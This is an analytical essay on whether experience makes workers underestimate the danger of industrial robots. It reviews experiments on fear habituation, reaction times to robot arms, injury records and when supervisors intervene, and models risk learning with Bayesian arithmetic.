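Workers who had the accident said afterwards that they had concentrated on sweeping because the vehicle seemed to move in a cycle and would not hurt them. They had noticed the vehicle and worked out its pattern. After at least ten harmless approaches, they expected the next one to be harmless too, which looks more like learning from a sample without accidents than like no longer hearing the vehicle. One student in Kim and Ahn's pilot said that he completely stopped hearing the alarm. But this happened when he felt short of time and began thinking about how to finish sooner, so the competing task may explain it better than repetition does.

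### Fading fear

Anxiety often makes people hold back. If it weakens with repetition, they may take greater risks than they did at first, even if their estimate of the odds of an accident hasn't changed. Haj-Ali, Glickman and Sharot (2025) tested part of this idea in *Escalating risk-taking is linked to emotional habituation*, using a virtual plank several hundred feet in the air. Their main experiment had 160 participants (117 women, average age 22) from a London university's volunteer pool.

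Each participant rode a virtual lift up to the plank 15 times and could walk as far along it as they liked for 20 seconds. A real plank on the laboratory floor lined up with the virtual one, which was about 5.5 metres long. Before each ride, participants rated their anxiety and their excitement from 0 to 10.

People on a high virtual plank walked further as the trials went on (a standardised coefficient of 0.25, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.21 to 0.30), while their anxiety and excitement declined (−0.06 each). Practice at walking on a plank doesn't explain the longer walks, because 29 of 30 people in a separate group reached the end on their first attempt when the virtual plank lay on the ground, compared with 8 of 159 on the high plank.

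Participants whose anxiety fell faster than others' also extended their walks faster (−0.249), and the same was true of excitement (−0.177). How anxious they were at the start did not predict how quickly they extended their walks. These links are small. Squaring the coefficients shows that the decline in anxiety accounts for about 6% of the variation in how fast people took more risk, and the decline in excitement for about 3%, so most of the variation must come from other factors.

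Haj-Ali and colleagues acknowledge that the results are correlational and that a third factor could explain them. An obvious candidate is a growing belief that nothing will happen, which could both calm people and encourage them to walk further. The researchers think it less likely that walking further reduced the anxiety. That explanation seems more plausible than they allow, because in exposure therapy, which they discuss as an application, people repeatedly approach what they fear until the fear subsides.

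The plank also could not hurt anyone. Just under half of the participants deliberately stepped off it at least once and had a simulated fall. Because the situation was safe, the decline in participants' anxiety was not an error. Participants in the main experiment were asked how anxious they felt but never how likely they thought an injury was, so the experiment can't show whether fear faded while the estimate of danger stayed the same. The equipment for measuring skin response failed after 53 participants, so the only evidence left is what people told an experimenter about their feelings. The result makes fading fear a plausible explanation for a lower sense of danger in operators who have worked near a machine for years, but the participants spent at most five minutes on the plank in total.

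### Learning from a record without accidents

A worker can reason well from a clean record and still underestimate the danger. Suppose each approach to a machine carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of injury, about three times the risk per entry in the invented robot cell. A new worker starts out believing the chance is 1%, a hundred times too high. How quickly the worker's estimate falls below the true risk depends on how the worker learns.

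Suppose a hasty learner's estimate of the danger starts at 1 in 100 and drops by 1% of its current value after every safe approach. After *n* safe approaches, the estimate is 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 1 in 10,000 after 459 approaches. At 2,000 approaches a year, this takes less than three months.

A Bayesian learner uses Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability given new evidence. Her starting belief is a Beta(1, 99) distribution, which averages 1% and carries about as much weight as 100 observed approaches with one accident. After *n* approaches and *k* accidents, her estimate is (1 + *k*)/(100 + *n*). If no accident occurs, her estimate falls to the true risk of 1 in 10,000 after 9,900 approaches, or nearly five years, and drops below it on the next one.

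| Safe approaches | Hasty learner's estimate | Bayesian's estimate | Workers still unharmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 100% |
| 459 | 1 in 10,080 | 1 in 559 | 96% |
| 2,000 | 1 in 54 billion | 1 in 2,100 | 82% |
| 9,901 | Practically zero | 1 in 10,001 | 37% |
| 20,000 | Practically zero | 1 in 20,100 | 14% |

The first safe approach lowers both learners' estimates by about 1%. Each further safe approach lowers the Bayesian's estimate by less, and the ten-thousandth lowers it by only about 0.01%. The hasty learner keeps cutting the estimate by 1% each time and is far too confident by the end of the first year.

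The Bayesian reasons correctly, but she too will underestimate the risk if she goes long enough without an injury. About 37% of workers go this long, making 9,901 approaches unharmed. After ten years, the 14% who are still unharmed put the risk at half its true value. If the injured workers had stayed and updated in the same way, the group's average estimate would be about 1.5 in 10,000, which is too high. But if workers leave after their first injury, the only ten-year veterans are those who were never injured, and they all underestimate the risk. A researcher who surveyed them might well conclude that experience had made them careless.

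They are wrong about this machine because its risk is higher than their records suggest. If machines' risks varied as the starting belief assumes, long clean records would come mostly from the safer machines, and the same low estimates would be right on average. Even after 9,900 safe approaches, the Bayesian should remain unsure. She still gives a 37% probability that the true risk is above 1 in 10,000, and a 5% probability that it is above 3 in 10,000. A veteran who treats five clean years as proof of a low risk claims more precision than the record supports.

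The calculation shows that a clean record can push an estimate too low, but real workers may not learn in either of these ways. In studies of decisions from experience, psychologists have participants try out gambles repeatedly instead of reading the odds. These participants tend to choose as if rare outcomes were even less likely than they are, whereas people who read the odds tend to give rare outcomes too much weight. Small samples explain part of the difference. If an option has a 1 in 20 chance of a large loss, someone who tries it ten times has a 60% chance of never seeing that loss.

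There is a similar contrast between a newcomer who has just heard about accidents in a safety course and a technician who has made thousands of entries without one. The contrast would also fit the high ratings that helicopter trainees gave to incidents that had never happened in their service. However, underweighting is a finding about choices, usually with small stakes. A person can choose as if a rare loss won't happen and still give a reasonable estimate of how often it does.

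### Confidence that grows with skill

An operator who improves with practice should become more confident, because skill reduces some risks. She underestimates the danger only if her confidence grows faster than her skill. Suppose practice halves an operator's chance of injury from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000, but she believes it has fallen to a tenth of what it was. She is right that she is safer than a newcomer, but she underestimates her own risk by a factor of five.

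There is little evidence for this in experienced operators. Thomson and colleagues could only conjecture that overconfidence explained the experienced helicopter pilots' riskier choices. The pilots may even have been somewhat aware of the problem. When they rated an incident of spatial disorientation, in which a pilot loses track of the aircraft's position or motion, those who thought overconfidence had more effect on the outcome also rated the incident as riskier. This link may be a coincidence, as may the patterns in their ratings of lightning strikes and birdstrikes.

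A better test would ask an operator to rate the danger of the same entry twice, once for herself and once for the newcomer. Both ratings should fall with experience if her record has taught her that the machine is safe, but only the rating for herself should fall if she has come to trust her own skill. Construction workers rated ladders and scaffolding as less dangerous for themselves than for a co-worker, as trust in their own skill would predict. To show that experience causes overconfidence, though, researchers would have to find that the gap between the two ratings grows over the years and exceeds the real difference in skill.

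### Why rare accidents are hard to learn from

In 1994, Bolger and Wright reviewed studies of expert judgement and found good performance in six and poor performance in nine. They explained the pattern with two conditions, which Wright and colleagues set out in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*. The first is ecological validity, which means that the questions match the expert's real work and use familiar units. The second is learnability, which means that the expert has good data or usable feedback to learn from. Experts should judge well if both conditions hold, poorly if either fails, and no better than novices if both fail.

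American weather forecasters meet both conditions. They forecast in probabilities as part of their job, have plenty of data, and find out the next day whether it rained. For some kinds of weather, their forecasts were more accurate than those from the statistical methods available at the time.

A technician asked to estimate the number of injuries per million entries may answer wrongly just because the units are hard to use. The format of a question can affect the answers. In one forecasting task, 29 of 36 students were better calibrated when they gave probabilities than when they gave odds. A researcher could reduce this problem by asking how many injuries the technician would expect in the plant over ten years.

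Better questions can't make up for feedback the technician never received. An injury that happens once in 10,000 approaches is too rare for one person to learn its frequency from experience, and her own precautions distort what she sees. Wright and colleagues cite Einhorn's (1980) example of a busy waiter who gives poor service to customers he expects to tip badly. They do tip badly, perhaps because of the service, and he concludes that he judged them correctly. Similarly, if the technician steps back whenever the arm pauses, she never finds out whether it would have hit her. After years without an injury, she may credit her caution when a good interlock kept her safe, or think the arm is harmless when her caution protected her.

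Colleagues can't supply the missing experience of accidents if they haven't had any either. Insurance underwriters, who did only slightly better than students at estimating causes of death, learn by matching the judgements of senior underwriters. They rarely find out who was right, because a customer may die twenty years into a policy. Similarly, a newcomer who learns from the technician that the arm never moves unexpectedly may adopt her underestimate of the danger before approaching the arm even once.

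Frequent feedback doesn't help people who ignore it. Wagenaar and Keren (1986) found that blackjack dealers, who see thousands of hands a week, judged the frequency of certain hands no better than other people did. They suggested that the dealers were not motivated to pay attention to the results. A technician with a production target may have just as little reason to remember how often the robot's arm paused unexpectedly.

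Thomson and colleagues argue that rare accidents are easier to learn about than this suggests, because their probabilities change slowly. The chance that a helicopter's hydraulic system fails is probably about the same this year as last year, so an old accident report is still useful, whereas the chance of rain changes daily. This argument applies less well to a robot cell that engineers keep altering. If they fit a heavier gripper or speed up the arm, the technician's five years without an accident become weaker evidence that the cell is safe.

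### Near misses and accident reports

Near misses can supply some of the missing feedback because they are more common than injuries. Suppose the arm has twenty near misses for every injury. If each approach carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of injury, a technician who makes 2,000 approaches a year would have about four near misses a year, with only a 2% chance of having none. If she knew the ratio, she could roughly estimate the injury risk within a year or two, instead of waiting decades for several injuries.

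A near miss is ambiguous. An operator may conclude that the robot arm nearly hit her or that she is quick enough to avoid it. If she decides she is quick enough, she becomes more confident, and her estimate of the risk stays the same or falls. Some researchers use simulated accidents in training, which have a less ambiguous outcome.

Accident reports pool many people's experience. Suppose that fifty workers each make 2,000 approaches a year to identical machines. Together they make 100,000 approaches and should have about ten injuries. A worker who initially put the risk at 1% and updated by Bayes' rule on the whole record would estimate it at 1.1 in 10,000 after one year, close to the true rate of 1 in 10,000. If she had only her own first year without an injury to go on, she would estimate 1 in 2,100, nearly five times too high. Sharing records can therefore make a nervous newcomer less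 worried. It can also make a relaxed veteran more careful, because ten years without an injury would have left the veteran's estimate too low.

Injury reports can correct a technician's estimate of danger, whether it is too low or too high, only if she also knows how many approaches ended safely. The plant therefore has to count approaches as carefully as injuries. The helicopter candidates took 21 hours of classes on flight safety and accident prevention and another 28 on emergencies, and this training may have inflated their ratings of rare incidents. A plant that circulates ten injury reports without mentioning the 100,000 approaches could inflate its workers' estimates in the same way.

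## How well do people judge danger close to a robot, and who gets hurt?

Injuries in a single robot cell are too rare to test how well people judge the danger, but reaction time can be used instead. Multiplying an arm's speed by the time a person needs to stop it gives the distance the arm travels before it stops. Anyone standing closer than that is relying on the arm to move as expected. In one experiment from the 1980s, students chose to stand much closer than that, especially when the arm was slow. The result may not apply to operators, though, and the main US injury records do not show how long the victims had worked with the robot.

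### How close do people stand to a moving arm?

*Human Motor Reactions to Dangerous Motions in Robot Operations* (Helander and Karwan, 1987), a report for NIOSH, describes an experiment in which Nagamachi told students to stand as close as they safely could to an approaching robot arm. The median distance they chose was 1.3 centimetres when the arm moved at 14 centimetres a second and 19.5 centimetres when it moved at 46. At those distances, the students had less than a tenth of a second to react to the arm at its slowest speed and about four tenths at its fastest.

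People generally need longer. Helander and Karwan also report a 1984 experiment by Sugimoto and colleagues, in which 11 people pressed a button that should have raised a robot arm. The arm moved towards them instead, as if they had pressed the wrong button, and they had to release the button to stop it. They took 0.53 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.45 seconds. Adding two standard deviations, to allow for slower reactions, gives 1.42 seconds. The table shows how far a robot arm travels in each of these times.

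| Reaction time | Arm at 14 cm/s | Arm at 25 cm/s | Arm at 46 cm/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.53 s (average) | 7.4 cm | 13.3 cm | 24.4 cm |
| 1.42 s (average plus two standard deviations) | 19.9 cm | 35.5 cm | 65.3 cm |

Nagamachi's students stood too close to stop the arm in time at either the fastest or the slowest speed, even with an average reaction time. They had about four fifths of the distance they needed at the fastest speed and less than a fifth at the slowest.

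Someone programming a robot with a teach pendant may need to keep their face 20 to 30 centimetres from the arm to see what it is doing, according to *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements* (Helander, Karwan and Etherton, 1987). If the arm moves at 14 centimetres a second, someone who takes 1.42 seconds to stop it does so after about 20 centimetres, just before it reaches their face. At 25 centimetres a second, the usual limit for this work, the arm travels 35.5 centimetres and hits them. Helander and colleagues call the usual limit arbitrary and say the lower speed, which is the limit recommended in Japan, seems to be the only one based on an experiment with people.

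Some people will take longer than 1.42 seconds, but we can't tell from the average and standard deviation how many participants did. A normal distribution would put only about 2% above that time, but it would also have more than one person in ten reacting before the arm moved, because the standard deviation is nearly as large as the average. The real times probably had a long tail of slow reactions. The arm also needs some distance to brake, and Sugimoto's participants already had a finger on the button.

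Slowing the arm down reduces the danger less than proportionally, because people take longer to notice a slow movement. Helander and colleagues asked nine men to hit an emergency button whenever an arm went past its target, which it did on three of every 20 to 30 movements. At 15 centimetres a second, the men took about 0.40 seconds to react and the arm overran by 6 centimetres. At 45 centimetres a second, they took about 0.25 seconds and it overran by 10.9 centimetres. The men had practised on two overruns and knew that more might come. A technician who has watched ten thousand correct cycles would probably react more slowly, although this experiment did not test that.

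People may also fail to distinguish between quite different robot speeds. Karwowski, Parsaei and colleagues (1992), in *Estimation of Safe Distance from the Robot Arm*, asked people to choose the smallest distance from which they could safely watch an arm moving at 10 to 50 centimetres a second, and to rate the danger at that distance. The ratings were lowest at 10 centimetres a second but did not differ significantly between 20 and 40, although at 40 the arm travels twice as far before anyone can react. This may not mean that people missed the difference in speed, because those who moved back far enough to make up for it should have felt equally safe. Karwowski and colleagues suggested that a safe speed for programming lies between 10 and 20 centimetres a second.

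Nagamachi's experiment comes closer to showing a real underestimate than the expert–novice comparisons do, because we can calculate the distance the students needed. But standing 1.3 centimetres from the end of an arm's path is safe as long as the arm keeps to its program, and the students may have assumed, reasonably, that a university would not let a robot hit them. Helander and Karwan had similar doubts about testing students in a laboratory and recommended studying robot operators at work. *A Robot Safety Experiment Varying Robot Speed and Contrast*, which tested how quickly people stop an unexpected movement, also used volunteers who did not program or maintain robots. These experiments are decent evidence that inexperienced people misjudge slow arms, but they can't show whether years of practice increase or reduce the error.

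### Why is a motionless robot dangerous?

A robot that is waiting for a part looks the same as one that has broken down. If the technician reaches into the cell during the wait and the part then arrives, the arm moves at working speed without warning. Sugimoto and Kawaguchi (1983), whom Helander and Karwan cite, listed five reasons why a robot may stop:

- Someone has pressed the emergency stop.
- Someone has paused the robot.
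- The machine has failed.
- The software is waiting for a condition, such as the arrival of a part.
- The robot has finished the job.

Helander and Karwan believe that even experienced operators struggle to tell why a robot has stopped and when it is safe to approach. This is plausible, but they give no figures for how often experienced operators get it wrong.

In another of Nagamachi's experiments, a robot dropped a part beneath its arm and then paused for up to four seconds. Students judged how hazardous it would be to pick up the part. They considered pauses of three or four seconds completely safe, whatever the arm's speed. Nagamachi disagreed and thought the robot should have been off. Helander and Karwan suspect that the experiment encouraged the students to answer as they did, and that people might judge differently at work.

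An observer may learn very little from seeing a robot stay still for a few seconds. Suppose that 99% of a robot's stops are programmed waits, equally likely to last any time up to ten seconds, and that the other 1% are faults that keep it still. After four seconds, 60% of the waits are still in progress. So about 98% of the stops that last this long are waits, and in those the robot will move again within six seconds. The observer can't conclude that there is a fault until ten seconds have passed.

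Even then, fixing the fault may restart the robot, because a technician who clears a jam or cleans a sensor may trigger the signal the program needs to continue. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, by the NIOSH researcher Layne (2023), describes a worker who was removing debris from an automated forklift when it reactivated and crushed them. In another case, someone accidentally tripped a light sensor, and a robotic platform struck the victim.

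Experience could reduce or increase this hazard. A technician who knows the program can recognise a normal wait that a newcomer would mistake for a breakdown. But if she has learned that the arm always waits six seconds at the conveyor, she may start reaching in during the wait. She could do this safely a thousand times and then be hit after an engineer shortens the wait to three seconds.

### Does feeling safer mean being safer?

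More recent experiments have tested collaborative robots, or cobots, which work beside people without a fence. In *Perceived safety in human–cobot interaction for fixed-path and real-time motion planning algorithms*, Tusseyeva, Oleinikov and colleagues (2022) studied 48 students and university employees. Each participant sorted and fitted small parts for four periods of four minutes while the cobot's arm moved cubes nearby. The arm ran a different control program in each period, and the order varied between participants.

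All four programs slowed or stopped the arm early enough to prevent it from hitting anyone while it was moving. For example, a part of the arm moving at one metre a second had to be at least 80 centimetres from the participant. Average perceived safety rose from 3.91 out of 5 in the first period to 4.27 in the second and 4.30 in the third, although the participants were no safer than before. That doesn't mean they underestimated the danger, because the arm was safe from the start. If anything, they were too nervous at first and their ratings became more accurate. The same rise beside a less well-protected arm could be a mistake, and the experiment did not test whether people would notice the difference.

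Reducing the arm's speed did not reliably make people feel safer either. One program kept the arm on a fixed path but slowed it when the participant's heart rate rose. Participants rated it 4.08 on average, compared with 4.31 for the same path without the extra slowing. Tusseyeva and colleagues suggest that the slower program stopped more often, which made people nervous.

The 14 participants who often interacted or worked with robots did not differ significantly from the other 34. With groups of this size, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations or more, roughly twice the rise during the session. Previous experience could therefore have had a larger effect than the session without being detected. The experienced participants were students and university staff, who may never have done factory work such as clearing a jam.

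Two NIOSH experiments in virtual reality varied the robot itself. In *Perceived safety during human-robot interaction with an autonomous mobile robot* (Haney, Ammons and Choi, 2026), 56 people who had worked in manufacturing, warehousing or a stockroom loaded boxes onto a robot that carries goods around a warehouse. The robot travelled at 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 metres a second, and participants rated their fear from 1 (never) to 6 (very much). On a straight path, the average rating was about 1.05 at every speed. On a curved path, where the robot was harder to see, the average rose from 1.05 at the slowest speed to 1.29 at the fastest. The robot's shelf height did not significantly affect fear.

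A real robot moving at 1.5 metres a second would have nine times as much kinetic energy as at 0.5, so a collision would be much worse on either path. People felt less safe at the higher speed on the curved path, but their fear did not change with speed on the straight path, where they may have thought a collision unlikely because they could see the robot coming. All these averages are near the bottom of the scale, and Haney and colleagues warn that the participants knew a virtual robot could not hurt them. Only nine participants had worked with robots, and their ratings did not differ significantly from the others'.

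An experiment with a virtual robot arm, *Effects of robot arm design and movement speed during human-robot interaction* (Haney, Ammons and Choi, 2025), appears to have used the same 56 people. Here fear did rise with speed, from an average of 1.18 at the lowest arm speed to 1.67 at the highest. Fear fell over the 27 trials, although the researchers had randomised the order of the conditions, so the robot was not becoming safer. The nine people with robot experience moved their hands faster beside the arm (p = 0.050) but did not report significantly less fear. Experience may change behaviour without changing how safe people say they feel, but with nine people and a borderline p-value, the result could also be chance.

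People may also differ in how much they respond to the odds. In a pilot study, Lin, Yang and colleagues (*Prospect Theory in Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, 2025) had people reach for a target while physically connected to a robot that sometimes helped and sometimes disturbed them. The probability of a disturbance ranged from 10% to 90%. Some participants adjusted their force to that probability, while others always compensated, even when a disturbance was unlikely. Those who always compensated may have perceived the same odds as the others but tolerated less risk.

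*Robot Navigation in Risky, Crowded Environments* (Suresh, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) compared people's stated willingness to take risks with their choices. At the University of California San Diego, 82 people imagined walking through a shop during the COVID pandemic and chose a route. The fastest route took 5 minutes and passed the most sick people, and the safest took 20 minutes. Participants also rated themselves on statements such as "I commonly make risky decisions". These ratings had essentially no relation to the routes they chose (p = 0.936).

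The study behind UC San Diego's 2024 press release *How Much Risk are Humans Willing to Take When Interacting With Robots?* doesn't support the release's claim that people underestimate how much risk they are willing to take. With both measures converted to scales from 0 to 1, the average choice was only 0.02 riskier than the average self-rating, well within the margin of error. Because the scenario contained no robot and the researchers told participants the chance that someone would cough on them, the study concerns risk tolerance and can't show whether people who feel safer near a robot are safer. It does give a reason not to predict a technician's behavior from a questionnaire about her willingness to take risks.

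### What do injury records show about experience?

One of the first Americans killed by a robot died at a die-casting plant in 1984, trapped between the back of the robot and a fixed pole. According to *Novel Robotic Arm Working-Area AI Protection System*, a paper on robot safeguards, he had 15 years' experience in die-casting but only one week of robot training, which he had taken three weeks earlier. The US public health agency, CDC (1985), reported that neither he nor his colleagues seemed to have recognised that the robot could crush someone against the pole. A count by years in the trade would class him as experienced, but he was new to the robot and may never have learned about the danger.

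Layne identified 41 robot-related deaths in the United States between 1992 and 2017. In 32 of them, a robot moving under its own power hit or crushed the victim. At least 24 deaths happened during maintenance. The records describe the maintenance task in 17 cases, and in 12 of those the victim was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or tracing a fault. Helander and Karwan summarise an older Swedish study by Carlsson, in which 13 of 36 accidents happened during programming, maintenance or start-up, although most of the 36 involved manually controlled machines.

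The share of death descriptions that mention maintenance rose from 42% in the first half of Layne's period to 73% in the second. The descriptions also became more detailed, so the rise may not mean that maintenance became more dangerous. The number of deaths is also uncertain. IndustryWeek's *Robot Safety* reports an earlier NIOSH count of at least 61 deaths between 1992 and 2015, which is about 50% more than Layne's count despite covering a shorter period. Layne points out that "robot" has no agreed definition and that his keyword search probably missed some cases.

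Non-fatal injuries are more common. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* reports 369 robot accidents that injured operators in South Korea between 2009 and 2019, more than 95% of them in manufacturing. In *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, Sanders and colleagues found 77 severe injuries in reports to OSHA in the United States from 2015 to 2022. They recommend more detailed reports and guards that can detect a single hand or finger.

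*Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest US collection, with 1,076 claims. Many did not involve misjudging a moving arm. About 21% were for overexertion and similar strains, such as those from lifting parts, and in 19% the robot had no power. The yearly number of claims fell by 51% over the period. The researchers credit better safety standards and technology, which is plausible, but they had no data on how many hours people spent near robots.

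Temporary workers in manufacturing made 98 of the Ohio claims. The researchers suggest that such workers often don't know the workplace and have had too little safety training. This hints at a problem among newcomers rather than veterans, but the claims don't show what share of the work near robots temporary workers did. Both Layne and the Ohio researchers report the injured workers' ages but not how long they had been in the job, and an older worker may be new to it.

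Even the number of injuries per robot is a poor measure of how workers behave. Helander and Karwan cite a Swedish study of 270 robots that found 15 accidents in two and a half years, or one per 45 robot-years. They compare this with one per 50 machine-years for industrial presses, previously the most hazardous machines. With only 15 accidents, the true rate for robots could easily be between one per 27 robot-years and one per 80. The rate also doesn't account for how many people approached each robot, or how often.

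Those numbers can differ greatly between tasks. At a factory that Helander and Karwan studied, operators cleaned the tip of a welding robot 30 times a day and reprogrammed its welding points about once a week. Both tasks brought them close to the arm. Over 48 five-day weeks, they would clean the tip 7,200 times and reprogram the robot about 48 times. If each task caused one injury a year, reprogramming would be about 150 times as dangerous per occasion, but a list of injuries would make the two tasks look equally dangerous.

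The same problem can make experienced workers look careless. In the hypothetical plant below, newcomers and veterans each enter robot cells 100,000 times, but the veterans clear most of the faults.

| | Newcomers | Veterans |
|---|---|---|
| Entries for routine loading | 90,000 | 10,000 |
| Injuries per 100,000 loading entries | 2 | 1 |
| Entries to clear faults | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| Injuries per 100,000 fault-clearing entries | 20 | 10 |
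| Expected injuries | 3.8 | 9.1 |

The veterans are half as likely as the newcomers to be hurt at either task, but they have 2.4 times as many injuries. Counting total entries or hours would not solve the problem, because both groups make the same number of entries. The plant would have to count entries separately for each task and level of experience with that robot.

Even those rates would not show whether veterans underestimate the danger. Veterans might have a higher rate at the same task because they get the most difficult faults. A skilled technician might have a low rate because her quick hands usually help her avoid injury, even if she badly underestimates the danger.

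## Do experts step in later than novices, and is later worse?

A technician who supervises a robot arm from outside its fence is out of its reach, but she has to decide when to press the stop button. The arm may injure a colleague if she presses it too late, and the robot gets little done if she presses it at every odd movement. In an experiment with a simulated robot, experienced supervisors waited longer than novices before they helped it, and the robot then explored more ground. Waiting was probably sensible there, because only the robot's progress was at stake. The result doesn't show how long experienced supervisors would wait if a late decision could injure someone.

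### When is it worth stopping the robot?

Suppose that *p* is the probability that the robot will hurt someone if the supervisor lets it run, *H* is the cost of that harm, and *C* is the cost of stopping. If the stop reliably prevents the harm, she should press the button when

*p* × *H* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/*H*.

If a stop counts as a loss of 10 units and an injury as a loss of 50,000, a supervisor's intervention threshold should be 10/50,000, or a one in 5,000 chance of injury. The technician and the newcomer who reacted differently to the arm's wide swing both estimated exactly this chance. With these losses, stopping the arm and letting it run were equally good choices, so neither of them was wrong. But the size of the loss assigned to an injury is partly a moral judgement. Someone who puts it at 1,000,000 should stop the arm at one in 100,000.

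Now suppose the supervisor perceives the probability as a fifth of its true value. She presses the button when *p*/5 exceeds 0.0002, so she waits until the true probability exceeds 0.001, or one in 1,000. Just below that point, she accepts an expected harm of nearly 50 to avoid a stop that costs 10. Her error matters only when the true probability is between one in 5,000 and one in 1,000. Below that range, she should let the robot run anyway, and above it, she stops the robot despite her error.

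The effect on her timing depends on how fast the danger grows. In the table, the probability of an injury is one in 20,000 when the arm begins to drift off its path and doubles every two seconds.

| Supervisor | Perceived probability | Cost put on an injury | Steps in after | True probability by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overestimates the risk | Five times the true one | 50,000 | 0 seconds | 1 in 20,000 |
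| Judges it accurately | The true one | 50,000 | 4.0 seconds | 1 in 5,000 |
| Underestimates it | A fifth of the true one | 50,000 | 8.6 seconds | 1 in 1,000 |
| Judges it accurately but tolerates more | The true one | 10,000 | 8.6 seconds | 1 in 1,000 |

A supervisor who underestimates the risk steps in at the same moment as one who tolerates more of it, although accident statistics might change the behaviour of only the one who underestimates it. Even a supervisor who judges the risk accurately looks slow compared with a newcomer who overestimates it.

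### How can knowing the robot make a supervisor slower?

An experienced supervisor may also wait because she knows what the robot can recover from. Suppose a mobile robot often pauses in front of obstacles. In 80 of every 100 pauses, it is planning a new route and poses no danger. In each of the other 20, a fault creates a one in 500 chance that the robot will lurch forward and injure someone.

A novice who can't distinguish the two kinds of pause faces an average risk of one in 2,500. At the costs above, the expected harm is 20 and a stop costs 10, so he is right to stop the robot at every pause. An expert who can recognise a fault stops it at only 20 pauses in 100. She may need to watch the robot for five seconds first, which would make her later than the novice even when she does step in.

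| Supervisor | Stops per 100 pauses | Cost of stops | Expected cost of injuries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice who stops every time | 100 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Expert who watches for five seconds, with no danger meanwhile | 20 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Expert who watches for five seconds, with half the danger falling in that time | 20 | 200 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Supervisor who can't tell the pauses apart and perceives a fifth of the risk | 0 | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

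Waiting is a large improvement on the novice's earlier intervention if nothing can go wrong while the expert watches. But if more than 40% of the danger falls within those five seconds, she would do better to step in as early as the novice does. She knows the same amount about the robot in both cases, but in the second it can hurt someone while she decides. A study in which it can't will therefore tend to make waiting look better.

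### Who helped the robot sooner in the simulated tunnels?

Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, compared supervisors with different amounts of experience. They recruited 27 staff and PhD students from Monash University and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. After the study, they used a questionnaire to sort participants into 11 novices with little or no background in robotics, 11 intermediates who knew some robotics but had never used the simulator, and 5 experienced users who had worked with the simulator for one to five years.

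Each participant watched a simulated tracked robot explore four unknown tunnels. The screen showed the robot's planned path, the view from its cameras and a map that grew as it moved. The aim was to explore as much of each tunnel as possible within a time limit. Participants could help once per tunnel by placing a waypoint, a spot on the map for the robot to drive to. The simulation ended when they placed it, and the researchers later ran it forward to see how much ground the robot would have covered.

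The robot's movements came from a recording, so everyone saw exactly the same behaviour up to the moment they stepped in. In each tunnel, the researchers had arranged a failure:

- The robot gets stuck in a narrow passage after an intersection.
- It explores a U-turn and becomes stuck at a dead end.
- It goes back along a tunnel it has already explored and misses a shorter, unexplored one.
- It struggles with a slope, tries again and gets stuck near an obstacle.

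Jiang and colleagues measured when each person stepped in relative to the moment when the robot had been stuck at the failure point for ten seconds. Novices stepped in significantly earlier than intermediate and experienced users, who waited until the robot was nearer the failure point. After allowing for differences between the tunnels, expertise accounted for about 10% of the variation in timing.

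The participants' explanations suggest that the more experienced ones were giving the robot a chance to recover. The robot had lost time at earlier points in the tunnels and then carried on. Novices tended to react when it stopped moving or came close to a wall. An intermediate participant reported waiting 10 to 20 seconds because the robot sometimes solved a problem in that time. An experienced user thought that even their own intervention in the second tunnel might have come too soon. This fits the expert in the pauses example better than it fits someone who underestimates a risk, although people don't always explain their own decisions accurately.

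The statistical evidence is weaker than the published p-value of 0.006 suggests. The 27 participants made 108 interventions, and the analysis left 96 residual degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent observations available for estimating random variation. It appears to treat each person's four interventions as if they came from four different people. Comparing three groups of people should leave only 24 degrees of freedom. If people who step in early in one tunnel tend to do so in the others, the true p-value is higher. A rough correction suggests that a correlation of about 0.2 between the same person's times would be enough to raise it above 0.05. With only five experienced users, one or two unusually patient people could also have shifted that group's average.

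### Did the novices do worse because they were early?

The robot explored more ground after help from experienced and intermediate users than after help from novices. It did not explore significantly more with a novice's help than it did alone, and some of the novices' interventions made it explore less.

These results are less reliable than the ones for timing. The overall test of the groups gave a p-value of 0.036, which is hard to reconcile with the values below 0.001 that Jiang and colleagues report for separate comparisons. The comparison with the unaided robot also appears to rest on one recorded run in each tunnel.

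Even if the difference is real, the novices' timing may not explain it. Experienced users also placed better waypoints, which directed the robot away from trouble. In the first tunnel, novices and intermediates sent it into the narrow passage where it would get stuck, and waiting another minute before doing so would not have helped. The researchers could have separated timing from the quality of the help by running the simulation forward with an expert's waypoint placed at the moment a novice stepped in.

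The rules of the experiment also penalised early help. A participant who used the single intervention on a minor delay had none left for the real failure, whereas a supervisor at work could help again. This matters most in the third tunnel, where the failure came close to the end of the mission. Few participants were still watching when the robot made its mistake, and few recognised it as a mistake. The robot explored more on its own there than with human help.

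The stakes in the tunnels also favoured waiting. If an unnecessary intervention wastes 5 minutes of exploration and a stranded robot loses 20, then by the formula above the supervisor should step in only when the chance of a stranding exceeds one in four. If a person were in the tunnel and the losses were 10 and 50,000, the threshold would be one in 5,000. The experienced users' patience suited a robot that could only waste time. Jiang and colleagues did not put a person in the robot's path, so they could not test whether experienced users would lower their threshold more than a thousandfold.

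### Were the experienced supervisors overconfident?

After the missions, participants rated their confidence in their interventions from 1 to 10. Novices averaged 7.0, intermediates 4.17 and experienced users 6.8. Only 19 of the 27 people answered: all five experienced users and seven from each of the other groups. The published test statistic is more than twice the value calculated from these averages and their spreads, but the difference would still be significant at the smaller value (p of about 0.002).

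The experienced users were about as confident as the novices, whose help achieved less. If years of practice steadily inflated confidence, the experienced users should have been the most confident. Jiang and colleagues suggest that novices may overestimate their abilities while intermediates have begun to see their own limitations. That is plausible, but the ratings had no benchmark, so the experienced users could equally have been too modest. Participants may also have meant different things by confidence, since someone can be sure that a robot needs help but unsure where to send it.

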